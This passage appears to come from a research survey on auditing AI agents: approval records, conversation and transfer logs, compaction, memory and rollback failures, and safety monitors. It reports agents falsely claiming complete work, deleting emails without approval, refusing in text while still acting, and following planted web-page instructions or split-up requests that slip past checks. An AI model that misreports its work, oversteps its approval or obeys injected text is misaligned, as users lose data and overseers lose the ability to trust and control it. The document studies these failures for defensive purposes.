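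The opposite problem is a series of permitted steps that together amount to a forbidden act. In the refund example, the agent was allowed to query the payment batch and to email the customer, but together those steps disclosed another customer's order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where data came from as the agent reads, transforms and shares it, and evaluates the combined consequence of the agent's steps before the next important action. A rule such as "summary totals only" then applies to where the outgoing content came from as well as to who receives it.

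### One approval, carried out more than once

Shah and Kathrotia cite *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when an agent reuses an approval. It begins with a $500 transfer that a person confirms once. The system issues a single-use token, a credential that permits one transfer, and the money goes out. The acknowledgement never reaches the agent, so the agent requests the transfer again. The system issues a new token under the same approval, and another $500 goes out, even though each token was used only once.

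The researchers tested how often agents repeat a proposal by running three model families on 282 high-risk actions. They used four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents made 4,036 equivalent repeat proposals, a rate of 39.8%.

| Uncertain outcome | Rate of repeat proposals |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Time-out | 46% |
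| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Every run was designed to include an uncertain outcome, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. A repeat proposal does no harm unless the system carries it out. But a system that tracked only used tokens issued a new one for every repeat request, so it offered no protection against this kind of reuse.

The researchers' alternative, CapLease, stores the approval itself as α = (σ, eᵤ, b), where σ identifies the action by its user, operation, full arguments and target, eᵤ is the person's confirmation, and b is the number of times the agent may carry out the action. The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and eᵤ, so a repeat request matches the existing record and gets no new permission. Each permitted use moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call, and to "committed" once the tool returns a receipt.

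CapLease prevented every duplicate permission in the tests and added an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action. A version that kept the same data on a server, without a CapLease token, did equally well, which suggests that the stored count prevents the duplicates. Neither version could guarantee that an action would have only one outside effect unless the receiving service also honoured an idempotency key.

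Shah and Kathrotia conclude that the approval's identifier and execution count belong outside the agent's conversation history, because a retry or rollback can cut or replay that history. For the refund email, b would be 1, so call 6 would use up the approval and the system would treat call 7 as a retry of call 6. The customer would get one email if the mail service recognised the key, but could get two if it didn't.

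### What the approver approved

An approval entry is useful only if it identifies what the person approved. Zhao describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve any email with an attachment before it is sent outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. But the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, had no record of a permission covering that recipient and attachment. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The confirmation proves only that the interface recorded an event under someone's account.

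Another email in the same case complied. Three separate systems (the agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway) recorded the same recipient and the same digest of the attachment.

One permission can list several documents for the same recipient, so the policy doesn't require a separate approval for every email. Zhao prefers this to constant prompts, which may lead people to approve without thinking. An auditor can still check each document against the list, but even the most detailed log can't show what the approver understood.

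In the refund example, the approver approved one exact text without knowing where the dental order came from, so the approval is poor evidence that anyone knowingly accepted the disclosure. How much blame the approver deserves is a separate question. The Cumulative Consent Ledger shows approvers an action's consequence and the data's origin. A similar screen could have revealed that the $2,400 order belonged to someone else.

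### One email or two

An auditor could treat the duplicate as part of the same action or as a second one. Li compares the number of effects a task required with the number that occurred, and counts any excess even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The same approach suits the refund email, because recording one action with two effects keeps the shared approval in one place and makes the duplicate obvious.

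Software needs a rule for grouping attempts into actions. In CapLease, an action's identity includes its full arguments, so calls 6 and 7 count as the same action but the refused draft is a different one. An action log built on that rule alone would separate the refusal from the redraft, and the auditor would lose the evidence that the agent may have got round the policy check.

The company could solve this with two identifiers: one for the exact text, to catch repeats, and one for the purpose, to group the drafts. The agent shouldn't assign the second, because it could then separate the next draft from a refusal by labelling that draft a new email. But ordinary code can't easily detect whether two drafts have the same purpose. Even recognising equivalent requests takes rules written for each tool. In Xu and colleagues' test on 648 pairs of calls, such rules cut the rate at which equivalent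 calls went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%.

### Acts that never happened

The software creates an action record only when an agent tries to do something, so it doesn't record omissions. Suppose the company requires the agent to check whether an email has gone out before sending it again. The agent skipped this check after call 6, and the log has no entry showing that.

Omissions may be the more common problem, at least in coding. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies obligations, its term for safety-critical steps that a task requires and the agent hasn't taken. For example, an agent may have good reason to use a secret key but fail to remove it afterwards. The paper examines runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether working code is also secure. With the model GLM-5.3, 57% of runs left an obligation unfulfilled, while 30% included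 a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%.

A run could count in both groups. The figures cover only runs whose code worked, and another model assigned the causes of failure, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The researchers then built a benchmark, ObligationBench, to test whether models can find omissions in the complete record of a run. It contains 240 coding and terminal runs, half of which have at least one unfulfilled obligation. Two experienced engineers reviewed the labels. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the missing steps. No existing model gave the full and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with omissions. A model the researchers trained for the task found 57.52% of the missing steps.

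These models were given the agent's actions and their results and still missed about half or more of the omissions, so a fuller action log probably wouldn't solve the problem. Five models found 43% of the missing steps on average when at most four actions followed the start of the earliest obligation, but only 25% when more than sixteen did.

That is a reason to record an obligation when it arises, and Shah and Kathrotia's format has a field for active obligations. In the refund example, the time-out would open an obligation to find out whether the email was sent, and only an answer from the mail service would close it. At the end of the task, the harness could list any obligations still open, but this works only for duties someone anticipated.

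An auditor also can't always treat a missing entry as proof that an action was not approved. In one of Zhao's cases, a storage migration destroyed the authorisation server's log for the hour in question. No surviving record contains an approval, but Zhao calls the case undecidable because the lost log may have contained one.

### Who draws up the list

The main objection to action records is that whoever lists the consequential acts decides what anyone can audit later. Keita and Homan describe their guarantee as "exactly as broad as D". A dishonest operator can leave embarrassing acts off the list, and an honest one can misjudge what matters, as could easily happen with the payment-batch query in call 2.

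A mistake in the list can have serious consequences. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wrongly marking a tool with outside effects as read-only. With correct labels, none of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe execution, but with the wrong label 9,302 did (97%). The test concerned a control that blocks actions, but a log that relied on the same labels would omit the same actions.

A defender of action records can reply that every log depends on a choice like this. A call log, for example, covers only the interfaces that somebody decided to intercept. A designation at least makes the choice explicit, and if an outside server signs it before the session starts, an auditor can read and object to it.

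Openness doesn't reveal the acts that go unrecorded, so Zhao recommends that a second system, outside the control of the agent's team, record the same class of acts. In the invented firm, the agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The gateway's log doesn't establish whether the agent sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account, but without it nobody would know there was a fourth email to investigate. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none.

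Zhao proves a related limit, assuming that the operator's team may omit actions from its log but never invents them. A single logged email with no matching approval in a complete log of permissions disproves the claim that a person approves every email. The team's records can never prove the claim, because they would look the same if the agent had sent another, unapproved email and the team had left it out.

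The reply is convincing for emails, payments and other acts that pass through a service with its own log. It is weaker for a deletion on the company's own server, where there may be no second system keeping a log. It also doesn't help with call 2, which had no outside effect for another system to record. An operator who keeps action records should therefore also keep the underlying call records, so that an auditor can trace an act back to a step nobody thought to list.

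## One record per conversation

A conversation record contains both the user's instruction to include nothing from other accounts and everything the agent did afterwards. The tool-call log and the action record of the refund email don't contain that instruction.

People usually state a purpose and a limit once and expect them to cover every later step. If the agent breaks that limit in an email twenty steps later, the record of the email contains the recipient and the text but not the limit. Similarly, if a user answers "yes, go ahead", an auditor has to find the question to know what the user agreed to. Litigants have already fought in court over access to complete conversations.

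### When every step is safe and the whole is not

A series of acceptable steps can also add up to a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, state this formally. They write an agent's run as a trace of actions (a) and observations (o):

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

Safety drift occurs when every step an agent takes is safe in its context, but the sequence as a whole violates a safety property. In one example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. Either action alone is safe, but doing the first and then the second is a data leak. If the agent had sent the email before opening the document, the email couldn't have leaked the credentials, so the record has to preserve the order of the actions.

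Someone can also split up a harmful request on purpose. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a small function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns the name of the computer's top-level directory. In the third turn, the user asks the agent to combine the two and run the result. An auditor who reads only that turn sees the agent calling two existing functions.

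The argument depends heavily on how much history counts as "context" in the formula. A checker that had the whole history when the agent proposed the email could refuse it, and that step would no longer count as safe. So the argument shows that nobody should judge a step without its history, but not that anyone must store that history as one document.

### What the SafetyDrift experiments show

Dhodapkar and Pishori reduce the history to three values: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo what it did. The first two can only rise. Twelve rules turn the values into one of five risk levels. Reading credentials puts a run at "elevated", and an irreversible network request after that puts it at "violated", where it stays.

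The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in simulated environments, repeating each about nine times. This gave 357 traces with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a second model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
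| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

For each type of task, the researchers estimated the probability of moving from one risk level to another in a single step. If P is the matrix of these probabilities, the chance of going from level i to a violation within h steps is the matching entry of Pʰ. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% starting from "mild" and 97% starting from "elevated".

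They then built a monitor that warns when this probability gets too high. On 72 test runs it caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs. A model that judged each step alone caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. When it was also shown the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations and wrongly flagged 16 safe runs.

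The type of task could explain nearly all of this apparently strong evidence for judging sequences. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without reading any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) across the 357 runs and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The published monitor caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs.

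The labels are also crude, because they mostly reflect which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, and ignore what an email said. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that in some of the runs they labeled violations, the agent may have properly removed the sensitive parts. If customer data counts as sensitive, the labels would count any email the refund agent sent after its queries as a violation, even one with nothing wrong in it.

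A live monitor has to predict what will happen before the email goes out. An auditor has the finished run, so she doesn't need the probabilities. She needs the steps in order, the sensitivity of each result and the text of the email, and a call log with full content and a shared session identifier could supply all of these. The user's permission or prohibition is harder to find in such a log, which is the better reason to keep the conversation.

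Software can keep some of this history without keeping the whole transcript. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that stores each session's state outside the agents. When an outgoing message contains a sensitive value that the system processed earlier, it can trace the value to its source. Partial rewrites and short numbers are among the difficult cases, and the refund email has both, since the second draft dropped the dental practice's name and kept "$2,400".

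### What the record contains

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for these records. Like Sharif's format for calls, it is an Internet-Draft. A record has an identifier for the session, the name of the model and its provider, and an ordered list of entries of five types:

- messages from the user or the agent
- tool calls with their arguments
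- tool results
- the model's reasoning, where the agent exposes it
- system events, such as the start or end of the session or a change of permissions

An entry can point to a parent entry, so an auditor can follow a conversation that branched. The format also has a separate place for the program that made the record, because that program's version affects how it translates the agent's original data.

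Several details of the format matter to an auditor. A "user" message can come from a person or from another agent. The reasoning may be available only in encrypted form, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that even visible reasoning might differ from what produced the action. In the February 2026 version, the session's start and end times are optional. A signed record must have a start time, but it goes in a header that the signature doesn't cover, so someone could change that copy without invalidating the signature.

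*Agentic process evidence* (2026) also proposes one log per session, as complete as the harness can make it. An optional field lists what the session produced or handled, such as a code change. The paper doesn't treat the log as evidence of how the session turned out.

*vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) adds the agent's record to vCon, an existing format for conversations between people. One file can then hold both what the customer read and what the agent did out of the customer's view. The draft recommends a single entry for the whole session when the record is kept as an archive, but one entry per tool call if someone may later have to remove parts.

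### Where products draw the line

McCarthy-Howe defines an agent session as one bounded run with a defined start and end. Products differ a good deal on where those are.

OpenClaw's *Session management* describes an agent that people can message through several chat services. In April 2026, OpenClaw started a new session at 4:00 every morning by default. In November, sessions had no automatic reset by default. The default settings could therefore produce a record of one day in spring and of several weeks in autumn.

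Microsoft's *Analytics overview* says that a conversation in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, times out after 30 minutes of inactivity. Conversations can also pause and resume, and one conversation can contain several "analytics sessions". Anthropic's *Work with sessions* describes a session as the prompt and every tool call, result and response. A developer can later continue the session or copy it into a new branch. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes two ways to schedule work, either inside the current conversation or outside it.

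| Product and type of work | When a new record begins |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, direct messages | When someone resets the session, by default |
| OpenClaw, scheduled jobs | At every run |
| Copilot Studio, conversations | After 30 minutes of inactivity, unless the conversation resumes |
| Copilot Studio, event-triggered agents | At every successful trigger |
| Nous Research, "heartbeat" | Never, because the work joins the current conversation |
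| Nous Research, "cron" | At every run |

Some conversation boundaries are set for billing rather than auditing. Microsoft's *See how many billed sessions your bot consumes* describes an older billing rule under which a session ended after 30 minutes without a message, after 60 minutes in total or after 100 turns. Someone who spent 70 minutes sorting out one refund would have had two sessions.

### Work that doesn't fit in one conversation

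If nobody resets an OpenClaw session, one record can run for months and cover dozens of unrelated tasks. Suppose a user tells the agent in March to copy the finance team on every refund email, and the agent stops doing so in June. The record contains the instruction but may not show whether it still applied. The model may also have stopped receiving the instruction by then, because OpenClaw uses compaction to shorten the model's input as the conversation grows.

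A scheduled agent may have no conversation. Its run starts in a fresh session, and the instruction behind it is in the conversation that set up the schedule. OpenClaw partly addresses this by storing the verified person who initiated a new automation as its creator, separately from its current owner. Nous Research's heartbeat keeps the work in the original conversation, but it inserts the standing instruction as an ordinary user message each time, so the transcript fills up with user messages that nobody typed at that moment. The record should mark these messages as automatic.

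Scheduled work can also fail to start. Microsoft notes that if a trigger fails and the agent receives nothing, no analytics session begins. An auditor who counts sessions would also need the schedule to notice that Monday's check of overdue refunds never ran.

Several people may share one agent. OpenClaw sends all direct messages to one session by default, and its documentation warns that this would let one user see another's private messages. Sharing also makes it unclear whose instructions count. Suppose Alice tells the refund agent to include nothing from other accounts, and an hour later Bob asks it to email a customer the full reason for a delay. To decide whether the agent broke a rule, the auditor needs to know who sent each message and who had authority over that email. The February draft by Birkholz and colleagues has no standard field for the individual sender of a user message,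 though developers can add one. McCarthy-Howe's format lists each party separately.

One purpose can also span several sessions. An agent may hand part of its work to subagents, whose activity can end up in separate records. The log format in *Agentic process evidence* has an optional field for the parent session, which helps when one session starts another but not when a user closes a conversation on Tuesday and resumes the same refund in a new one on Wednesday. The attacker who split a deletion over three turns could also split it over three sessions if the functions remained on disk. Memory that an agent carries between sessions weakens the boundary between them further. An auditor needs all related sessions to share a task identifier, and someone has to decide which sessions are related.

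OpenClaw lets users open an "incognito" thread, whose transcript stays in memory and expires within 24 hours. The agent can still use its normal tools there, so it can send an email that remains after the transcript is gone. OpenClaw keeps some audit data about these threads, but not their content. A company that relied on transcripts alone would have to turn this feature off.

### Transcripts nobody reads

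A session with hundreds of tool calls is too long for most people to read, so a company may use another model to read it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied how models judge whether agents have completed their tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, the judges treated longer and more complex series of actions as evidence of success, so a long transcript could make a failed run look better.

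The model may also skip some of the material. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software repository or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough to fit in the model's input. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, but left files unopened in 53 of its 100 runs.

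These were files rather than audit transcripts, but the job is similar enough to be a warning. A company that gives an agent 200 transcripts to check should use the tool records to see which ones it opened. Separate entries for each call and result also help human auditors, who can go straight to the emails and work backwards.

### Why the agent's account is not evidence of the act

A transcript contains both what software observed and what the model wrote about it. Birkholz and colleagues presented their draft with the question "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" An auditor has to tell the software's observations from the model's claims, and the two can look much alike.

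*MCAIR* (2026) gives a formal test. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the run and R the agent's final report. The function φ_exec is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and 0 if it doesn't. The function φ_report is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The report overstates what happened when:

φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

In other words, the report claims completion and the run doesn't support it.

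In the file-review test, Smyth and colleagues found that 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Nobody had pressured the agents or told them to lie. The false claims also hid real failures, because agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

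Smyth and colleagues could detect these false claims because the transcript listed the files each agent had opened. This is a good reason to keep complete records, which have to include the subagents' work. Coding tools store that work in different ways, and the researchers had to collect the subagents' sessions before they could tell what the agents had read in each run.

Other false claims can be detected only by checking data outside the conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared agents' claims with the actual state of the apps they were using. Among AppWorld agents designed to signal completion explicitly, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. An auditor may need the app's own data as well as the transcript to find such claims in ordinary use.

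A model may also refuse a request in its text and still issue the forbidden tool call, as Dai and colleagues point out. Someone who read only the visible dialogue would conclude that the model had not acted.

A signature doesn't solve this problem. If the harness signs a transcript that contains "I have sent the email", the signature helps prove that the sentence is in the original record, but the email may never have been sent. Zhao wants every record used in an audit to come with its writer's name, and the same rule makes sense for each transcript entry.

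Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that a dispute starts with the questions of who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. Neely cites a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model blocked a $40 one, regardless of the model's output. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but that a company needs a record independent of the agent's own account once the agent spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer.

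### The refund email as a conversation

The table lists the main entries in the refund conversation by writer, assuming that the harness saved the full text and that the policy check returned a reason.

| Entry | Writer | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | User | The email must include nothing from other accounts |
| Result of call 2 | Payment database | The disputed order belongs to another customer |
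| Refusal of call 3 | Policy check | The first draft named that customer |
| Second draft | Model | The agent removed the name and kept the order |
| Approval | Approver | A person accepted the second draft |
| Time-out of call 6 | Harness | No confirmation arrived in time |
| Closing message | Model | The agent told the user it had sent the email |

The user set a limit in the opening request. Anyone who compares that limit with the email and the result of call 2 can see that the agent broke it, which could not be determined from the seven tool-call records alone.

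The reason for the refusal might also appear in a full call log, but it is easier to understand next to the user's instruction. When the agent wrote the second draft, its input already contained the user's limit and a warning that the first draft had named another customer. The approver had seen neither. If the company had kept only the approval and the final text, an investigator could easily have blamed the approver for the whole leak.

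The transcript doesn't show why the agent kept the order. It may have misunderstood the limit or changed only what the check had flagged. Any visible reasoning would be worth reading, but it would still be the model's own account. Like the call log, the transcript can't show how many emails arrived.

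## Records of what passes between steps

A saved transcript contains everything the user and the agent wrote, but late in a long job the model may be working from different text. The harness may have replaced the first hour of the conversation with a summary, added a note from an earlier session and removed a step the user rejected. An auditor who finds an instruction in the transcript can't assume it was still in the model's input when the agent acted.

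Shah and Kathrotia propose one audit record for each state transfer, which is any movement of content between the places where an agent keeps it. They argue that many failures start when the harness makes such a transfer, and that ordinary logs leave out the content that was moved.

### Four stores and eight transfers

Information passes between an agent's steps through four places. The working context is the model's current input, along with anything the model's server has cached from processing it. The session history is the full transcript of one run, kept outside that input. Persistent memory holds notes that last from one run to the next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a mail account.

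| Transfer | What the harness does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Brings a tool result or web page into the context | The page contains an attacker's instructions |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories into the context | One of the memories is out of date or planted |
| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a summary or placeholder | The summary omits a limit the user set |
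| Memory write | Saves something for later runs | Nobody has verified it |
| Consolidation | Merges stored notes | The merged note loses its source |
| Action | Changes the environment | The agent had no permission |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Part of the discarded work remains |
| Delegation | Passes a task and some context to another agent | An error travels with the task |

Shah and Kathrotia group the failures into three kinds: the harness admits unchecked content, loses information when it rewrites content, or restores an earlier state incompletely. An auditor therefore needs evidence that shows where content came from, whether it survived each rewrite, and whether each recovery was complete.

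As an example of unchecked content, they cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. They also cite a study of developers' rule files for coding agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Rules like these depend on the model reading and following them, so they stop working if the text drops out of its input.

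### Summaries that drop the user's limits

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test around the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "continue" that gave no authorisation.

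In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted at least one without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all.

A conversation record of such a session would show a clear instruction followed by a deletion, and a reader would probably conclude that the model disobeyed. A record of the compaction would show that the harness had removed the instruction from the model's context before the deletion. That moves much of the blame from the model to whoever designed or configured the harness.

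In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different limits into long chat histories, and the compactors kept only 17% of them on average. The conditions were harsh because most of the compactors used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each history was stitched together from about 128 separate conversations. GPT-5.4-mini, a proprietary model, kept from 6.7% to 98% of the limits, depending on the test.

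The figure is higher in real sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 269 user constraints from 44 coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81%. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The refund user's instruction to include nothing from other accounts belongs to the last group.

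Long jobs need many summaries, and the model writes each one partly from the one before. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild software under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The experiment doesn't show that losing a rule leads an agent to break it, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

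Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that compaction weakened compliance with organisational policies 8.3 times as much as it weakened compliance with hard safety norms. A plausible reason is that a model may refuse to leak a password even without a reminder, but it can't apply a company's approval limit unless somebody puts the limit in its input.

Summaries also add things that weren't in the original record. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary lists the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent then sends every title it found, including ones the friend never asked for. A list of dropped limits wouldn't reveal this error. The auditor would need the summary itself, with a link from each entry to its source.

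The most promising remedy is to keep the limits separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a list of limits, which the harness attached to each summary. The list kept over 90% of the limits. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a small evaluation in which summaries lost every planted fact at the first compaction, while a store held by the harness delivered all ten through 138 compactions. An auditor can also compare such a list with what the model received at any step.

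### Memories that lose their source

Suppose an outside document mentions that the user lives in Seattle, and the user never confirms it. If the agent stores only "The user lives in Seattle", it may rely on that claim in a later session to change the user's profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse, in which a claim is kept but the limits on its use are lost. Even if the claim is true, the stored memory no longer shows that it came from a source with no right to authorise the change.

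The researchers wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim. In one history, the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations.

That figure includes every combination that failed even once in 350 cases. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority they shouldn't have had, 8.2% entered memory with their limits intact, and 74.0% never entered memory. The 49th combination avoided the failure only because it stored none of these claims.

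The researchers then gave agents the unlabelled memories directly. The agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases, about as often as they took the same action when the user had authorised it (49.4%). They couldn't distinguish the two cases using the text alone. In a test of the whole process, a stored label for the source's authority cut forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero and left success on legitimate tasks at about 40%.

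### Rollbacks that leave something behind

When a model processes text, its server can store the intermediate values it computes in a KV cache to avoid processing the same text again. If an application deletes a rejected step from its transcript but keeps using the old cache, the model still responds as though the step were there.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with an agent that had to send a sensitive file to a company's finance desk. An earlier, rejected step had named an attacker's address instead. When the model chose where to send the file, the researchers gave it exactly the same text in both conditions and varied only the cache. With the leftover cache, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache prevented all 25.

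The 63 cases came from nine attacks on each of seven open-weight models. Two models failed every time, two failed sometimes and three never did. The problem arises only when an application keeps reusing a saved session. Caches that look up the exact text of each request are safe. Zhang and Yang record the hidden caches of commercial providers as "unknown".

This failure is unusually awkward for an auditor because the attacker's address appears nowhere in the request. The researchers confirmed that the rollback feature in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, had correctly removed the rejected step from its saved state, but the old cache still changed the decision.

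### The fields of a transfer record

Shah and Kathrotia propose one format with six groups of fields for all eight transfers. Harness code writes each record into a hash chain that the agent can't edit.

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| (i) Position | Type of transfer, step, session, time and the previous record's digest |
| (ii) Authority | Who or what acted, for which principal, under which permission, and how many times the agent has used that permission |
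| (iii) Inputs | Identifier, digest and labels for each piece of content that went in |
| (iv) Outputs | The same for what came out, with pointers to full text in a separate store |
| (v) Checks | Each check, its result and whether it used a model, plus open obligations and the user's limits |
| (vi) Snapshots | For actions and rollbacks, the saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory, and the server cache that belongs with them |

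Each piece of content has one label for how trustworthy its source is and another for how sensitive the content is. The identifiers in groups (iii) and (iv) form the content's lineage, the recorded links to its sources. An auditor can follow these links from an email, through a memory or summary, to the web page or database result the email drew on.

If the refund agent had written "a large equipment order under dispute" in the email, searching the call log for "$2,400" would have missed the leak, but the lineage would still have led back to call 2. A sensitivity label on the result of call 2 might also have stopped the second draft, which the policy check let through.

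The harness can record the text the model received but not which parts it used. If every output inherits the strictest label of anything in the input, even a harmless email from the refund agent would count as a leak, as it would under Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels. When Zhan and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on memories, forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones.

The harness can record lineage more precisely if it tracks the source of each claim, or has the model summarise trusted and untrusted material separately. Tracking each claim usually requires a model's judgement, which can be good. The best labeller that Zhan and colleagues tested matched the reference label for 98.7% of stored memories. But a model that reads untrusted text to label it is also a target for attack.

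Shah and Kathrotia therefore prefer fixed checks wherever they work. Ordinary code can compare digests, match account numbers before and after a summary, and confirm that a restored workspace has a fresh cache, but it can't determine whether a paraphrase preserved the meaning of a user's limit. To check that, they would extract the limits from the user's messages before any untrusted content arrives, and have a model look for each one in the summary. If any limit is missing, a fixed rule would block or repair the summary. The harness saves the model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review the check.

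### One failure across two sessions

Shah and Kathrotia describe a five-step failure that runs across two sessions. Their version is abstract, so the table adds invented details.

| Step | What happens | What the records preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | The refund agent reads a long web page with a hidden instruction to copy refund emails to an outside address | The page's source, digest and low-trust label |
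| 2. Compaction | The page fills the context, and the summary omits the user's rule against saving anything from websites | The user's limits before and after, with that rule missing |
| 3. Memory write | The agent saves the hidden instruction as a note | A link from the note to the page |
| 4. Context assembly and action | A week later, a new session loads the note and the agent copies an email to the outside address | The note among the email's inputs, and the permission the agent used |
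| 5. Rollback | The harness restores the workspace, but the server keeps the session's cache | A restored snapshot with no fresh cache identifier |

An auditor would start from the email in step 4. That session's transcript shows the agent following its own note, but not where the note came from. The lineage traces the note to the web page, and the compaction record shows why the agent saved the note despite the user's rule. The rollback record marks the session's later decisions as possibly unreliable, and should also list the email as an effect that no rollback can reverse.

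Researchers have measured most of these links separately, but Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that there is no benchmark yet for chains that combine injected instructions, lossy summaries, memory failures and incomplete rollbacks.

### The 240-run comparison

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of their system in Python and compared record formats on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign, with approved actions, compactions, memory changes and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained planted faults, 20 from each of six families:

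- injected instructions with a forged statement of their source
- user limits dropped in compaction, some of them through paraphrase
- memories that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or handled tainted data

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs wrongly flagged | Root-cause step correctly identified |
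|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans kept no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged many privileged actions that someone had approved. The fixed checks on transfer records missed only user limits that were lost when text was paraphrased. Adding model-based checks caught most of these.

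The researchers also removed groups of fields to see how often an auditor could still find the step where the fault began. Without the lineage in groups (iii) and (iv), the rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without the permissions and cache links in groups (ii) and (vi), it fell to 65.0%, and without the before-and-after comparisons in group (v), it fell to 83.3%.

These results are a poor guide to how the record would perform elsewhere, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the record, built the system and chose the faults. Each family of faults matches a failure that the record's fields were designed to capture. A log of tool calls has no field for a server's cache, so it was bound to miss the cache faults. The log's 16.7% is 20 of the 120 faulty runs, exactly the size of one family. The test mainly confirms that a record with a field for each planted fault can reveal those faults, much as Nian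 and colleagues' proof about missing fields would predict.

The effects of removing fields also depend on the mix of faults. Each family had 20 runs, and real failures are unlikely to divide so evenly. For a company whose agents often lose instructions in compaction but rarely roll anything back, group (v) would matter more and group (vi) less.

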